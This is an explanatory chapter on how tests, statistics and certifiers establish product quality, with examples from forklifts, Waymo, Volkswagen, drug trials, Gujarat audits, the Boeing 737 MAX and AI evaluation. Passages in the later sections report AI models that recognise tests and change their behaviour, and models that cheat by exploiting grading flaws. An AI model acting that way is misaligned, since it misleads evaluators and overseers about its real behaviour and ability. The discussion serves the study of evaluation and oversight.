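### Starting without a record

Treating newcomers badly protects the value of an established name, but it also harms honest newcomers. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar expect buyers to be slow to take up new AI agents and to pay less for them, which would also give these systems fewer chances to learn from real work. Pallais's theory explains why a market may not correct this. The first employer bears the risk of hiring an unknown worker, but if information about the worker's performance becomes public, the worker and later employers benefit. Unless the worker can compensate the first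 employer, employers hire too few newcomers.

A software developer is often better placed than Pallais's workers to build a track record. It can offer the first customers a free trial or a low price, and a good result helps to sell every later copy. A small developer that can't afford this is closer to the freelancers' position, and even a successful trial is evidence only about the version and building involved. A developer can also submit the system to a test, which requires no earlier customers.

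## What a passed test shows

A warehouse wants to know how carefully a supplier engineered a forklift, but a test shows only whether the forklift passed. To infer the supplier's care from the result, the warehouse has to know how often careful and careless work pass the test, and what share of suppliers were careful to begin with.

### From a test result to a probability

In the earlier example of a fleet that the supplier finishes before the sale, a carefully engineered fleet passes the test with probability 0.95 and a cursorily engineered one with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under careful work divided by its probability under cursory work. For a pass, the ratio is 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. For a fail, it is 0.05/0.8, or one sixteenth, so a fail is 16 times as likely after cursory work as after careful work.

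Using Bayes' rule, the buyer multiplies the odds they gave before the test that the supplier is careful by this likelihood ratio to get the new odds. If half of all suppliers are careful, the odds start at 1 to 1. A pass raises them to 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83%, and a fail lowers them to 1 to 16, or about 6%. Counting gives the same answer for a pass. Of 100 careful and 100 cursory suppliers, 95 careful and 20 cursory ones pass, so about 83% of the 115 that pass are careful.

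The same result means different things in different markets:

| Share of careful suppliers before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 1% |
| 50% | 83% | 6% |
| 90% | 98% | 36% |

If only one supplier in ten is careful, nearly two thirds of the fleets that pass are the result of cursory work, even though the test catches 80% of such work. If nine in ten are careful, more than a third of the fleets a buyer rejects for failing are the result of careful work.

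A second pass on an independent test would multiply the odds by 4.75 again and raise the buyer's estimate from 83% to about 96%. But if the warehouse reruns the same course with the same software, the course will probably miss the same faults again, so a second pass adds little. The buyer also has to know how many attempts the supplier made. If the supplier reports only the best of five independent attempts, a pass raises the buyer's estimate from 50% to just 60%, because about two thirds of cursory fleets would also pass at least once.

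In practice, the buyer does not know the figures 0.95 and 0.2. A tester could estimate them by planting known faults in some machines and counting how many the course exposes. Without such an estimate, the buyer knows that a fleet passed but not how likely a bad fleet would be to pass.

### The rule of three

Some tests consist of many repeated trials in which the tester counts failures. Suppose a forklift makes *n* trips without dropping a pallet, and let *p* be its chance of dropping one on any trip. If the trips are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result, set this chance at 5%:

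(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trips without a dropped pallet, the warehouse can say with 95% confidence that the forklift drops fewer than one pallet in 100, because a worse forklift would have had less than a 5% chance of completing those trips without a drop. The 95% accounts for luck in the test, but calculating the probability that the forklift is good also requires Bayes' rule and a starting estimate of that probability.

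Showing that serious failures are rare takes a lot of testing under this rule. The carefully engineered fleet in the example has a 10% chance of a serious failure each year. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet does no worse than that, the warehouse would need 29 fleet-years without a serious failure. Ruling out the cursory fleet's 40% would take only six fleet-years, but the warehouse would still have to run, for example, three fleets for two years before deciding whether to buy.

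### Driverless cars and road deaths

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to be shown to be safe in this way. They started from the record of American drivers, which *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance, and no known fleet was then that large. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the rule becomes roughly 4.7. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other ways of demonstrating safety and that regulation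 would have to adapt as evidence came in.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now nearly covered that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. That is about 50 million more than in its previous report, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

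Waymo makes no claim about deaths alone because, it says, it has not driven far enough in the areas where it operates for a statistically significant result. It groups deaths with serious injuries instead. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet exactly that dangerous would have a 5% chance of causing none, so even a record of no deaths would only just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

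The same mileage shows far more about injuries, because they are more common. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Waymo may have been somewhat lucky, but even with 8.8 crashes, the upper end of the 95% interval for a count of three, the reduction would be about 85%. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction is 82%.

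Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but the evidence is stronger for Los Angeles. Waymo had driven 67.1 million miles there, so by the rule of three its true rate is probably below 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, well under the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta it had driven 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta result alone is therefore compatible with a fleet that is worse than human drivers.

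*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), offers an outside check. From the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, IIHS kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities and years. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

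IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies must report their crashes but not their mileage, and no other company publishes its mileage. A company with a poor crash rate has no reason to do so. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the announcement, adds that reading crash narratives one by one will become unworkable as fleets grow.

Critics also question whether average human driving is the right comparison. Some quoted by Infobae argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with a national mix of old cars and distracted drivers mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, still in peer review, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than the newest ones. If that result holds up, the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Waymo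 also adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human injury rate. Removing that adjustment would still leave a reduction of about 74%, down from 82%.

A harder problem is that the 271 million miles were driven on many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. It uses a separate approval process to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. As with Cruise's recalled cars, miles driven on old software are weaker evidence about the next version.

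### Whether the test resembles the job

The likelihood ratio holds only for conditions like those in the test. Testers call a test valid for a purpose if its results predict performance in that use. Suppose carefully and cursorily engineered forklifts differ mainly in how they handle ramps and people on foot, and the test course is flat and empty. Both fleets might then pass 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass would be 1, and the warehouse would learn nothing about the supplier from it.

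Waymo's record has limits of this kind. The comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities have no appreciable snowfall. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. However many miles the results cover, they provide little evidence of how the cars would perform in a snowy city or on an unmapped road.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that when a system contains software whose workings testers cannot inspect, nobody knows how it will perform in untested scenarios. An engineer can often infer how a conventional machine will handle a load between two tested ones, but a learned program may handle both tested loads and fail on one in between. The guidebook also warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often vague, inconsistent or impossible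 to test. For example, if a contract requires "safe operation around people" without defining it, a supplier can hardly fail a test of that requirement.

Simulation lets testers cover more situations without waiting for rare events. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results depend on how accurately the cars, streets and reactions were simulated. The cases also come from human mistakes, so they would be unlikely to include a car that stops after hitting someone and then pulls over with the person underneath, as a Cruise car did.

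AI models have an even wider range of uses. For *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), NPR interviewed several people who run or study such tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results are very informative about anything outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less accurate as testers move from a single model to a system built around it and then to several AI agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce still considered evaluations some of the best evidence the industry has about safety.

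Evaluators also have little time. According to NPR, SecureBio, which tests what models can do in biology, had agreed to five business days of access to OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four, so it narrowed its assessment. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, said outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Short tests cover fewer situations, so they are more likely to miss dangerous behaviour that appears only in unusual ones, and a clean report is weaker evidence that a model is safe. The companies set these terms, and some evaluators depend on the companies for access.

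### Products that do well only on the test

A supplier that knows the test can work on passing it instead of on the quality the test is meant to measure. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing a "defeat device", software that detected an official emissions test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where they emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust fumes on ordinary roads.

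Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI model may come to behave differently under test without anyone programming it to. Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models that increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. A badly behaved model that can tell a test from real use may pass as often as a well-behaved one, in which case a pass is no evidence of which kind it is. The developer can benefit from this behaviour without having intended it, and customers still depend on the developer to look for it.

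Models can also cheat on the tasks themselves, for example by exploiting a flaw in the program that marks their work. In June 2026 the evaluation nonprofit METR estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11 hours when cheated attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours when they counted as successes. Neither choice is obviously right, since a model that cheated might or might not have been able to do the task honestly. Readers who didn't know the scoring rule would get very different ideas of the model depending on which figure they saw.

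Mallen told NPR he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of any goal that extends far beyond the task. If so, the cheating is less dangerous, but a test that a system has gamed is still a less reliable measure of its ability.

Even partial gaming can make a test much less informative. Suppose a cursory forklift supplier learns the layout of the test course and adjusts its software until the fleet passes with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2. The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 4.75 to about 1.6. If half of suppliers are careful, a pass now raises the buyer's estimate to only about 61%, instead of 83%. If only half of the cursory suppliers tune their fleets, a pass raises the estimate to about 70%, so honest suppliers still lose credibility because others might have cheated. Tuning also makes cursory work more profitable.

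The warehouse can recover much of the lost information by changing the course without notice. If the fleet was tuned only to the old layout, its chance of passing drops back toward 0.2. Comparing its scores on the old and new courses also helps, because a carefully engineered fleet should do about equally well on both. The road measurements that exposed Volkswagen relied on the same principle, as do Zhu and colleagues' disguised queries to AI services. Unannounced testing is harder with a model that can detect small signs that a scenario is artificial, and a tester who fails to disguise the test may not find out.

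### When a worthless product is worth submitting

The calculations so far take as given the share of careful suppliers among those tested. But suppliers decide whether to submit a product, and the test influences that decision. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) studies this with the example of a drug regulator. Only the company knows whether its drug works. It can pay $10 million for a clinical trial, which leads to approval 5% of the time if the drug is useless and 80% of the time if it is effective.

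Suppose a trial costs $10 million and a useless drug has a 5% chance of passing it. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect only $5 million from the trial, so it doesn't run one, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company can expect $50 million from the same trial, so it gains $40 million on average by submitting a drug that it knows to be useless. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be useless.

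A supplier profits on average from submitting a worthless product when the false-pass rate multiplied by the prize exceeds the cost of the test. At a 5% rate, the prize has to be more than 20 times the cost. A forklift test with a false-pass rate of 20% is much easier to exploit. If the supplier pays 10 for the test, submitting a fleet it has already built with cursory effort is profitable on average if the sale would bring in more than 50.

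Bates and colleagues apply the calculation to simplified versions of three approval routes at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), assuming that the trials cost $50 million in total. Dividing that cost by each false-approval rate gives the prize at which a placebo would break even:

| Simplified route | Chance that a placebo passes | Break-even prize |
|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
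| One trial with a stricter threshold | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Two trials, of which one must succeed | 4.94% | About $1 billion |

The loosest route is less strict than the FDA's usual practice, but Bates and colleagues point out that the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. They worry when people who propose relaxing standards of evidence weigh the benefits to patients but don't consider which drugs companies would submit under the looser standard.

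### Paying according to the strength of the evidence

Bates and colleagues propose making bluffing unprofitable by capping a company's earnings according to the strength of its evidence. They measure strength with an e-value, a nonnegative number calculated from the test results that averages at most 1 if the product is worthless. The regulator sets the cap at the cost of the test multiplied by the e-value, so a company with a worthless product cannot expect to earn more than it paid for the test.

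The likelihood ratio is an e-value. A cursory forklift fleet passes 20% of the time, scoring 4.75, and fails 80% of the time, scoring 0.0625, so its average score is 0.2 × 4.75 + 0.8 × 0.0625, which is exactly 1. If the test costs the supplier 10, the cap is 47.5 after a pass and about 0.6 after a fail. A supplier with a cursory fleet expects to earn 10, which only covers the cost of the test. A supplier with a careful fleet expects to earn about 45 and keeps about 35 after paying for the test.

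A cap of 47.5 is far below the 220 that the warehouse would pay, so one test of this quality is too weak to justify the sale. Two independent tests would cost 20. If a fleet passes both, the likelihood ratios multiply to about 22.6, and the cap rises to about 451. The warehouse can then offer the full 220 for a double pass. A cursory fleet passes both tests only 4% of the time, so its supplier would spend 20 on tests for an expected payment of 8.8 and has no reason to enter.

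Bates and colleagues prove that these contracts are the only ones that protect a regulator who doesn't know how many worthless products will be submitted. Any contract that lets worthless products make a profit can do more harm than good if there are enough of them. A company that could earn at most a fixed prize would choose, from the permitted contracts, an all-or-nothing test with a false-pass rate equal to the test's cost divided by the prize. That rate is 2% if the prize is 50 times the cost and 20% if it is five times the cost. In the second case, the customary 5% would be stricter than deterrence requires and would needlessly reject some good products.

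The proposal works only if the regulator controls the prize for passing or adjusts the test to the size of the prize, but the FDA does not cap drug companies' prices or profits. The company also has to know whether its product is good, because a developer who wrongly believes in a bad product will submit it anyway. The model does not cover what a supplier does after passing.

The deterrent also depends on the test being expensive for the company taking it, and software tests can be very cheap. A developer who pays $10,000 for an evaluation and expects to earn $100 million from a pass would profit on average from submitting a worthless system unless the false-pass rate were below one in 10,000. Few tests of AI models could meet that standard. An entry fee could deter worthless submissions, as the cost of trials does for drugs.

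### Trials of different sizes, early stopping and checklists

In Bates and colleagues' basic model, every company runs the same trial. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) let companies choose how many people to test and pay for each one. They show that a company whose product is worse than the existing standard does best with the smallest trial the regulator allows, because luck plays a larger part in small samples. The minimum trial size therefore matters as well as the threshold for passing.

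Hossain and colleagues also count good products that never reach the regulator as errors. A strict threshold deters companies from submitting products they believe are ineffective, but it can discourage a company with an effective drug for a rare disease if the expected sales don't justify the risk of failing. They fitted their model to three major categories of drugs and found that the customary 5% threshold suited drugs with about the median revenue, which leaves open how well it suits drugs that earn much more or much less.

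Evidence about automated systems often arrives gradually, and the supplier may decide when to stop collecting it, which can make an ordinary test unreliable. A company that checks its results at five evenly spaced points, and stops as soon as one check looks significant at the 5% level, has about a 14% chance of passing a worthless product. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends Bates and colleagues' contracts to this situation. It uses a running measure of evidence, called an e-process, that averages at most 1 for a worthless product no matter when the company stops.

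Such a measure allows the principal to pay in stages. A worthless product has at most a one in 10 chance of ever reaching an evidence level of 10, and at most a one in 100 chance of reaching 100. Suppose entry costs the forklift supplier 10. The warehouse could promise 50 when the evidence first reaches 10 and another 500 when it reaches 100. Each promise is worth at most 5 on average to a supplier with a worthless fleet, so together they are worth no more than the entry cost. Even if that supplier can keep the first payment when the evidence later weakens, it cannot profit on average by stopping at a lucky moment. The model assumes that the supplier pays only to enter, not for each round of testing. Chugg and colleagues also cite work by Velasevic and colleagues that uses such tests in contracts to protect customers from an AI provider that secretly downgrades its model.

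For some rules, testing a system's behaviour cannot provide a perfect deterrent, however good the statistics. A perfect deterrent would make entering the market unprofitable for every provider that breaks the rule while keeping it profitable for every provider that complies. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a regulator who sees only a system's behaviour can achieve this only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant.

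Checklists typically fail this condition. Suppose a rule requires forklift software to succeed on more than 80% of trials in narrow aisles and more than 80% on ramps, with an equal number of trials in each place. One program scores 95% in aisles and 70% on ramps, and another scores the reverse, so both break the rule. A supplier that switches between them at random scores 82.5% in both places and complies without improving either program. The supplier's expected reward from this mixture is the average of the two programs' expected rewards. If the regulator has made both programs unprofitable, the mixture is unprofitable too. So is a single program that scores 82.5% in both places, because its results look the same as the mixture's.

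Singh and colleagues suggest that a regulator in this position can demand more than the rule requires, so that no mixture of failing systems qualifies. In the forklift example, the best programs that still break the rule score 100% in one setting and 80% in the other, and mixing them equally gives 90% in both. The regulator would have to require an average above 90%, and would lose the suppliers whose software meets the original rule but averages 90% or less.

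## Certification and the incentives of the certifier

A certificate lets a buyer rely on someone else's examination without having to design a test, run it or understand the results.

One examination can serve many buyers. If 20 warehouses are considering the same model of forklift and a test costs 10, testing separately costs them 200 in total, and some will probably buy without testing to save money. A certifier can test the model once for 10 and tell all of them the result. It also sees far more forklifts than any one warehouse, so it is more likely to learn how often bad ones pass the test.

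The buyer gives up some detail in return. *Coarse Grades*, an economics paper on how certifiers grade products, notes that organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories, which issue pass-or-fail labels, typically keep the exact test results confidential. A warehouse manager who sees only the label can't tell whether the forklift passed easily or narrowly, or how it did on ramps.

A buyer that relies on certification also takes on a second agent, the certifier. A warehouse cannot watch the supplier build a forklift or the certifier examine it, and the supplier often chooses and pays the certifier. The certifier can save money by examining carelessly, or please the supplier by passing a bad machine, while the warehouse bears the consequences.

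### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

Even an honest certifier may prefer to tell buyers very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies a certifier that learns a seller's quality and then chooses what to reveal. Lizzeri found that, in a class of markets, a certifier without competitors does best to reveal only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and that it can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

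To illustrate with the forklifts, suppose a finished fleet is worth from 0 to 300 to a warehouse, with every value equally likely, and only the supplier knows the value of its own fleet. The supplier has no other use for the fleet. A certifier can measure the value exactly at no cost, and it charges every supplier the same fee.

If the certifier publishes each fleet's exact value and charges a fee of 75, only suppliers whose fleets are worth more than 150 pay for a certificate. A supplier with a fleet worth exactly 150 would keep 75 after the fee, the same as it would get without a certificate, because uncertified fleets sell for their average value of 75. Half of all suppliers pay, so the certifier earns an average of 37.5 per supplier, and no other flat fee would earn it more.

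If the certifier instead approves every fleet worth more than nothing and publishes no other details, warehouses will assume that a fleet without a certificate is worthless. Every supplier then needs a certificate. Certified fleets sell for their average value of 150, and the certifier can charge almost all of that for each certificate. It earns four times as much as before, although warehouses learn nothing from a certificate that every fleet has.

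Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, note that this result depends on two features of Lizzeri's model. First, the goods would be sold even without certificates, so certification only changes who gets the money. Second, the certifier cannot charge different prices for different certificates. If the forklift certifier could charge each supplier the value it had measured, it would earn the same average of 150 while publishing all its measurements.

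Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler (2024) departed from Lizzeri's assumptions by letting the seller's costs vary with quality, and found that the certifier's most profitable design still results in partial disclosure.

A certificate that every fleet receives would not reduce moral hazard, because suppliers would get it whether or not they were careful. But the certifier has some reason to make its certificates informative, because fleets are worth less when nobody takes care, and it can then charge less. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) studied a market where quality depends on the seller's effort. They found that a certifier gives sellers more reason to provide high quality and makes the market more efficient, but that quality stays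 below the level sellers would provide if buyers had full information.

The earlier forklift test suggests why a certifier that charges a fee may settle for less care than would be best for the warehouse and the supplier together. The supplier had to pass the test before selling its fleet, and it did careful work only if its margin on the sale exceeded about 26.7. The certifier's fee comes out of that margin. At a price of 220, a fee of 200 for each pass would leave the supplier 20, and the supplier would skimp on care. The certifier therefore has to keep its fee below about 193, and it would have to charge still less to induce more care.

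### Whether the buyer or the supplier should pay

Stahl and Strausz conclude that the seller should pay a certifier that always tells the truth, even though it seems natural for the buyer to pay, since the certifier would then work for the party that needs the truth.

Suppose a certifier can distinguish perfectly between a careful forklift fleet worth 270 and a cursory one worth 180. If suppliers buy the certificates, a careful supplier will get one and sell for 270. A warehouse that sees no certificate will infer that the fleet is cursory and pay 180, so it learns the quality of every fleet, including those nobody examined. Careful work costs 20 and, once certified, raises the price by 90, so a supplier will pay up to 70 for the certificate.

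If the warehouse buys the examination, it learns nothing about a fleet that it leaves unexamined. Let *μ* be the probability that a fleet is careful, and suppose the supplier asks for the average value of such a fleet, 180 + 90*μ*. Without an examination, the warehouse breaks even on average by buying. With one, it buys only if the fleet is careful, and then gains 90(1 − *μ*). The examination is therefore worth

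90 × *μ* × (1 − *μ*)

to the warehouse. That comes to 22.5 if *μ* is 0.5, but only 8.1 if *μ* is 0.9. A certifier that sells to buyers can charge most when they are most uncertain, and Stahl and Strausz show that it sets its fee so as to keep them as uncertain as it can without driving good sellers out of the market.

They also find that the certifier earns more by selling to suppliers than to buyers, even when a supplier can choose whether to produce high or low quality. This prediction fits car manufacturing, where the supplier of a part, not the car maker, requests the test in about 80% of cases. Buyer-paid certification can do better when a subsidy keeps the price below the cost of testing, because buyers can discipline suppliers by checking only some of the goods.

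Stahl and Strausz deliberately leave out capture, in which a certifier comes to serve the firm it examines, and say that differences in manipulation could overturn their results. They mention Stiftung Warentest, a state-subsidized tester of consumer products. It used to order test items directly from manufacturers, but found that manufacturers were manipulating them and now buys them in shops.

Capture matters most when a certifier has few clients. Suppose a certifier finds that a client's fleet fails the standard. If it refuses the certificate, the client takes its business elsewhere. If it grants the certificate, it has a one-in-five chance of being exposed and losing all its clients. A certifier that cares only about money will refuse only if the client accounts for less than a fifth of its business. It would therefore refuse if it had 50 equal clients but grant the certificate if it had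 three.

### The Gujarat experiment

Research on auditors' incentives was mostly theoretical until Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, changed those incentives in a real market and measured the results.

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams have to renew their certification every two years, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board can strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

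Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 for an audit. The researchers concluded that auditors often did not take all the required measurements.

The researchers worked with the board on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put a random half of the plants under a reformed system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, with four changes:

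- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these repeat measurements backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

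Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. When the engineering colleges took their own measurements at these plants, 59% of the readings exceeded it. The auditors had also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit:

| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
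| Usual system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the usual system, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a plant complied. The reform cut this false reporting by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance less often at plants under the reform, so the reform changed how the same firms behaved and did not simply attract more honest ones.

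The reformed plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the comparison plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, it fell to 0.11, though they argue that the extreme readings were genuine.

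Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The board's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

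Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the incentive helped, but the researchers did not randomize its introduction. They argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who expected no backchecks could take the higher pay without doing better work. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks.

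The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits. The reform lasted only two years, and they warn that the people doing the backchecks might eventually collude with auditors. Even so, the results are strong evidence that better checks can reduce moral hazard as well as reveal it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A plant in Gujarat had to hire an outside firm, but in American aviation the manufacturer's own employees do some of the certification work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates it to companies such as Boeing under Organization Designation Authorization, a programme mandated by Congress. Good Morning America reports that critics say this delegation creates a conflict of interest.

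In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had a flight-control feature called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency from its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

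Boeing's authorized representatives were employees who did delegated work for the FAA. They acted as agents of both Boeing and the FAA, and Boeing paid their salaries. According to Business Jet Traveler, the committee documented several cases in which representatives failed to give the FAA information that could have made the aircraft safer. In one case, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not relay them to the FAA, and Boeing did not make adequate design changes.

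Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA examined MCAS. According to Good Morning America, House investigators said the company did not classify MCAS as a safety-critical system and played down its novelty to avoid greater scrutiny and extra pilot training. A certifier that depends on the applicant to identify what is new or dangerous gives the applicant influence over its own evaluation.

More independent inspectors might have helped with both problems, but the FAA did not always listen to the independent experts it had. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), the committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". The Gujarat reform changed the auditors but not the regulator, so a similar reform at the FAA would not have stopped managers from ignoring an accurate report.

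The standard was also inadequate. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said the aircraft "was compliant and not safe". The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, denied that the certification system was broken but conceded that it could improve. If DeFazio was right, an honest and careful certifier applying the same rules could also have approved the aircraft.

### Systems that learn or decide for themselves

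Writing adequate standards for autonomous systems is harder still. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) explains that certifiers often assume they can list all of a system's hazards in advance and that the list will not change during the system's life. An autonomous forklift in a busy warehouse meets new situations, so the list may be incomplete. If the forklift also learns while working, it may develop behaviour that did not exist when the certifier examined it.

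Existing standards also assume a human operator. Regulators expect a trained pilot to behave professionally but rarely spell out what that involves. Fisher and colleagues note that a pilot will notice if a wing comes off, so no rule requires anyone to keep checking that the aircraft has two wings. Software that replaces the pilot needs an explicit way to detect such faults.

One proposal is to start from the licences that people need to do the same work as the software. A certifier would list what the human licence tests and choose a suitable way to test software for each item. A written exam, for example, may show that a person understands the rules, but a program could memorise the answers without being able to apply them, so the certifier would have to test the program in situations where it needs the rules. The certifier would also list qualities that the human licence never tests, such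 as common sense and a wish to stay alive, and decide which of them the software needs.

The requirements have to cover useful work as well as safety. Fisher and colleagues point out that an air traffic control system could prevent every collision by grounding all aircraft. A warehouse forklift could likewise avoid hitting anyone by never moving, so the warehouse's standard should also state how many pallets it has to move per hour.

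A safe system sometimes has to break a rule. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a drone about to crash that can avoid a populated area only by entering a forbidden zone where nobody lives. They propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers. The first handles immediate reactions, such as keeping an aircraft level, the second follows explicit rules, and the third applies general principles when the rules do not fit. The certifier could then examine each layer with suitable methods.

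If engineers can describe a layer precisely, they may be able to prove mathematically that it meets a requirement, using techniques called formal methods. Fisher and colleagues consider formal methods the most reliable route to certification, but the proof applies to a simplified model of the system, and building that model requires knowing how the system works. A certifier could instead build a model from records of the system in operation, but would then be certifying only the behaviour in those records.

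These difficulties also make it harder to catch a bad certifier. In Gujarat, an engineering college could measure the same chimney ten days later and compare two numbers. If a certifier approves a forklift as "safe around people" and the forklift later injures someone, the certifier can argue that the standard was vague, that the software had changed or that nobody could have foreseen the situation. If vague standards cut the chance of being caught from one in five to one in 20, the money-minded certifier described earlier will refuse a bad client only if that client provides less than 5% of its business.

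### AI evaluators and California's laws

Evaluators of the most advanced AI models have few possible clients and need those clients' permission to do much of their work. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Other evaluators have told State Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they have to be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that she asked what they avoid saying as a result.

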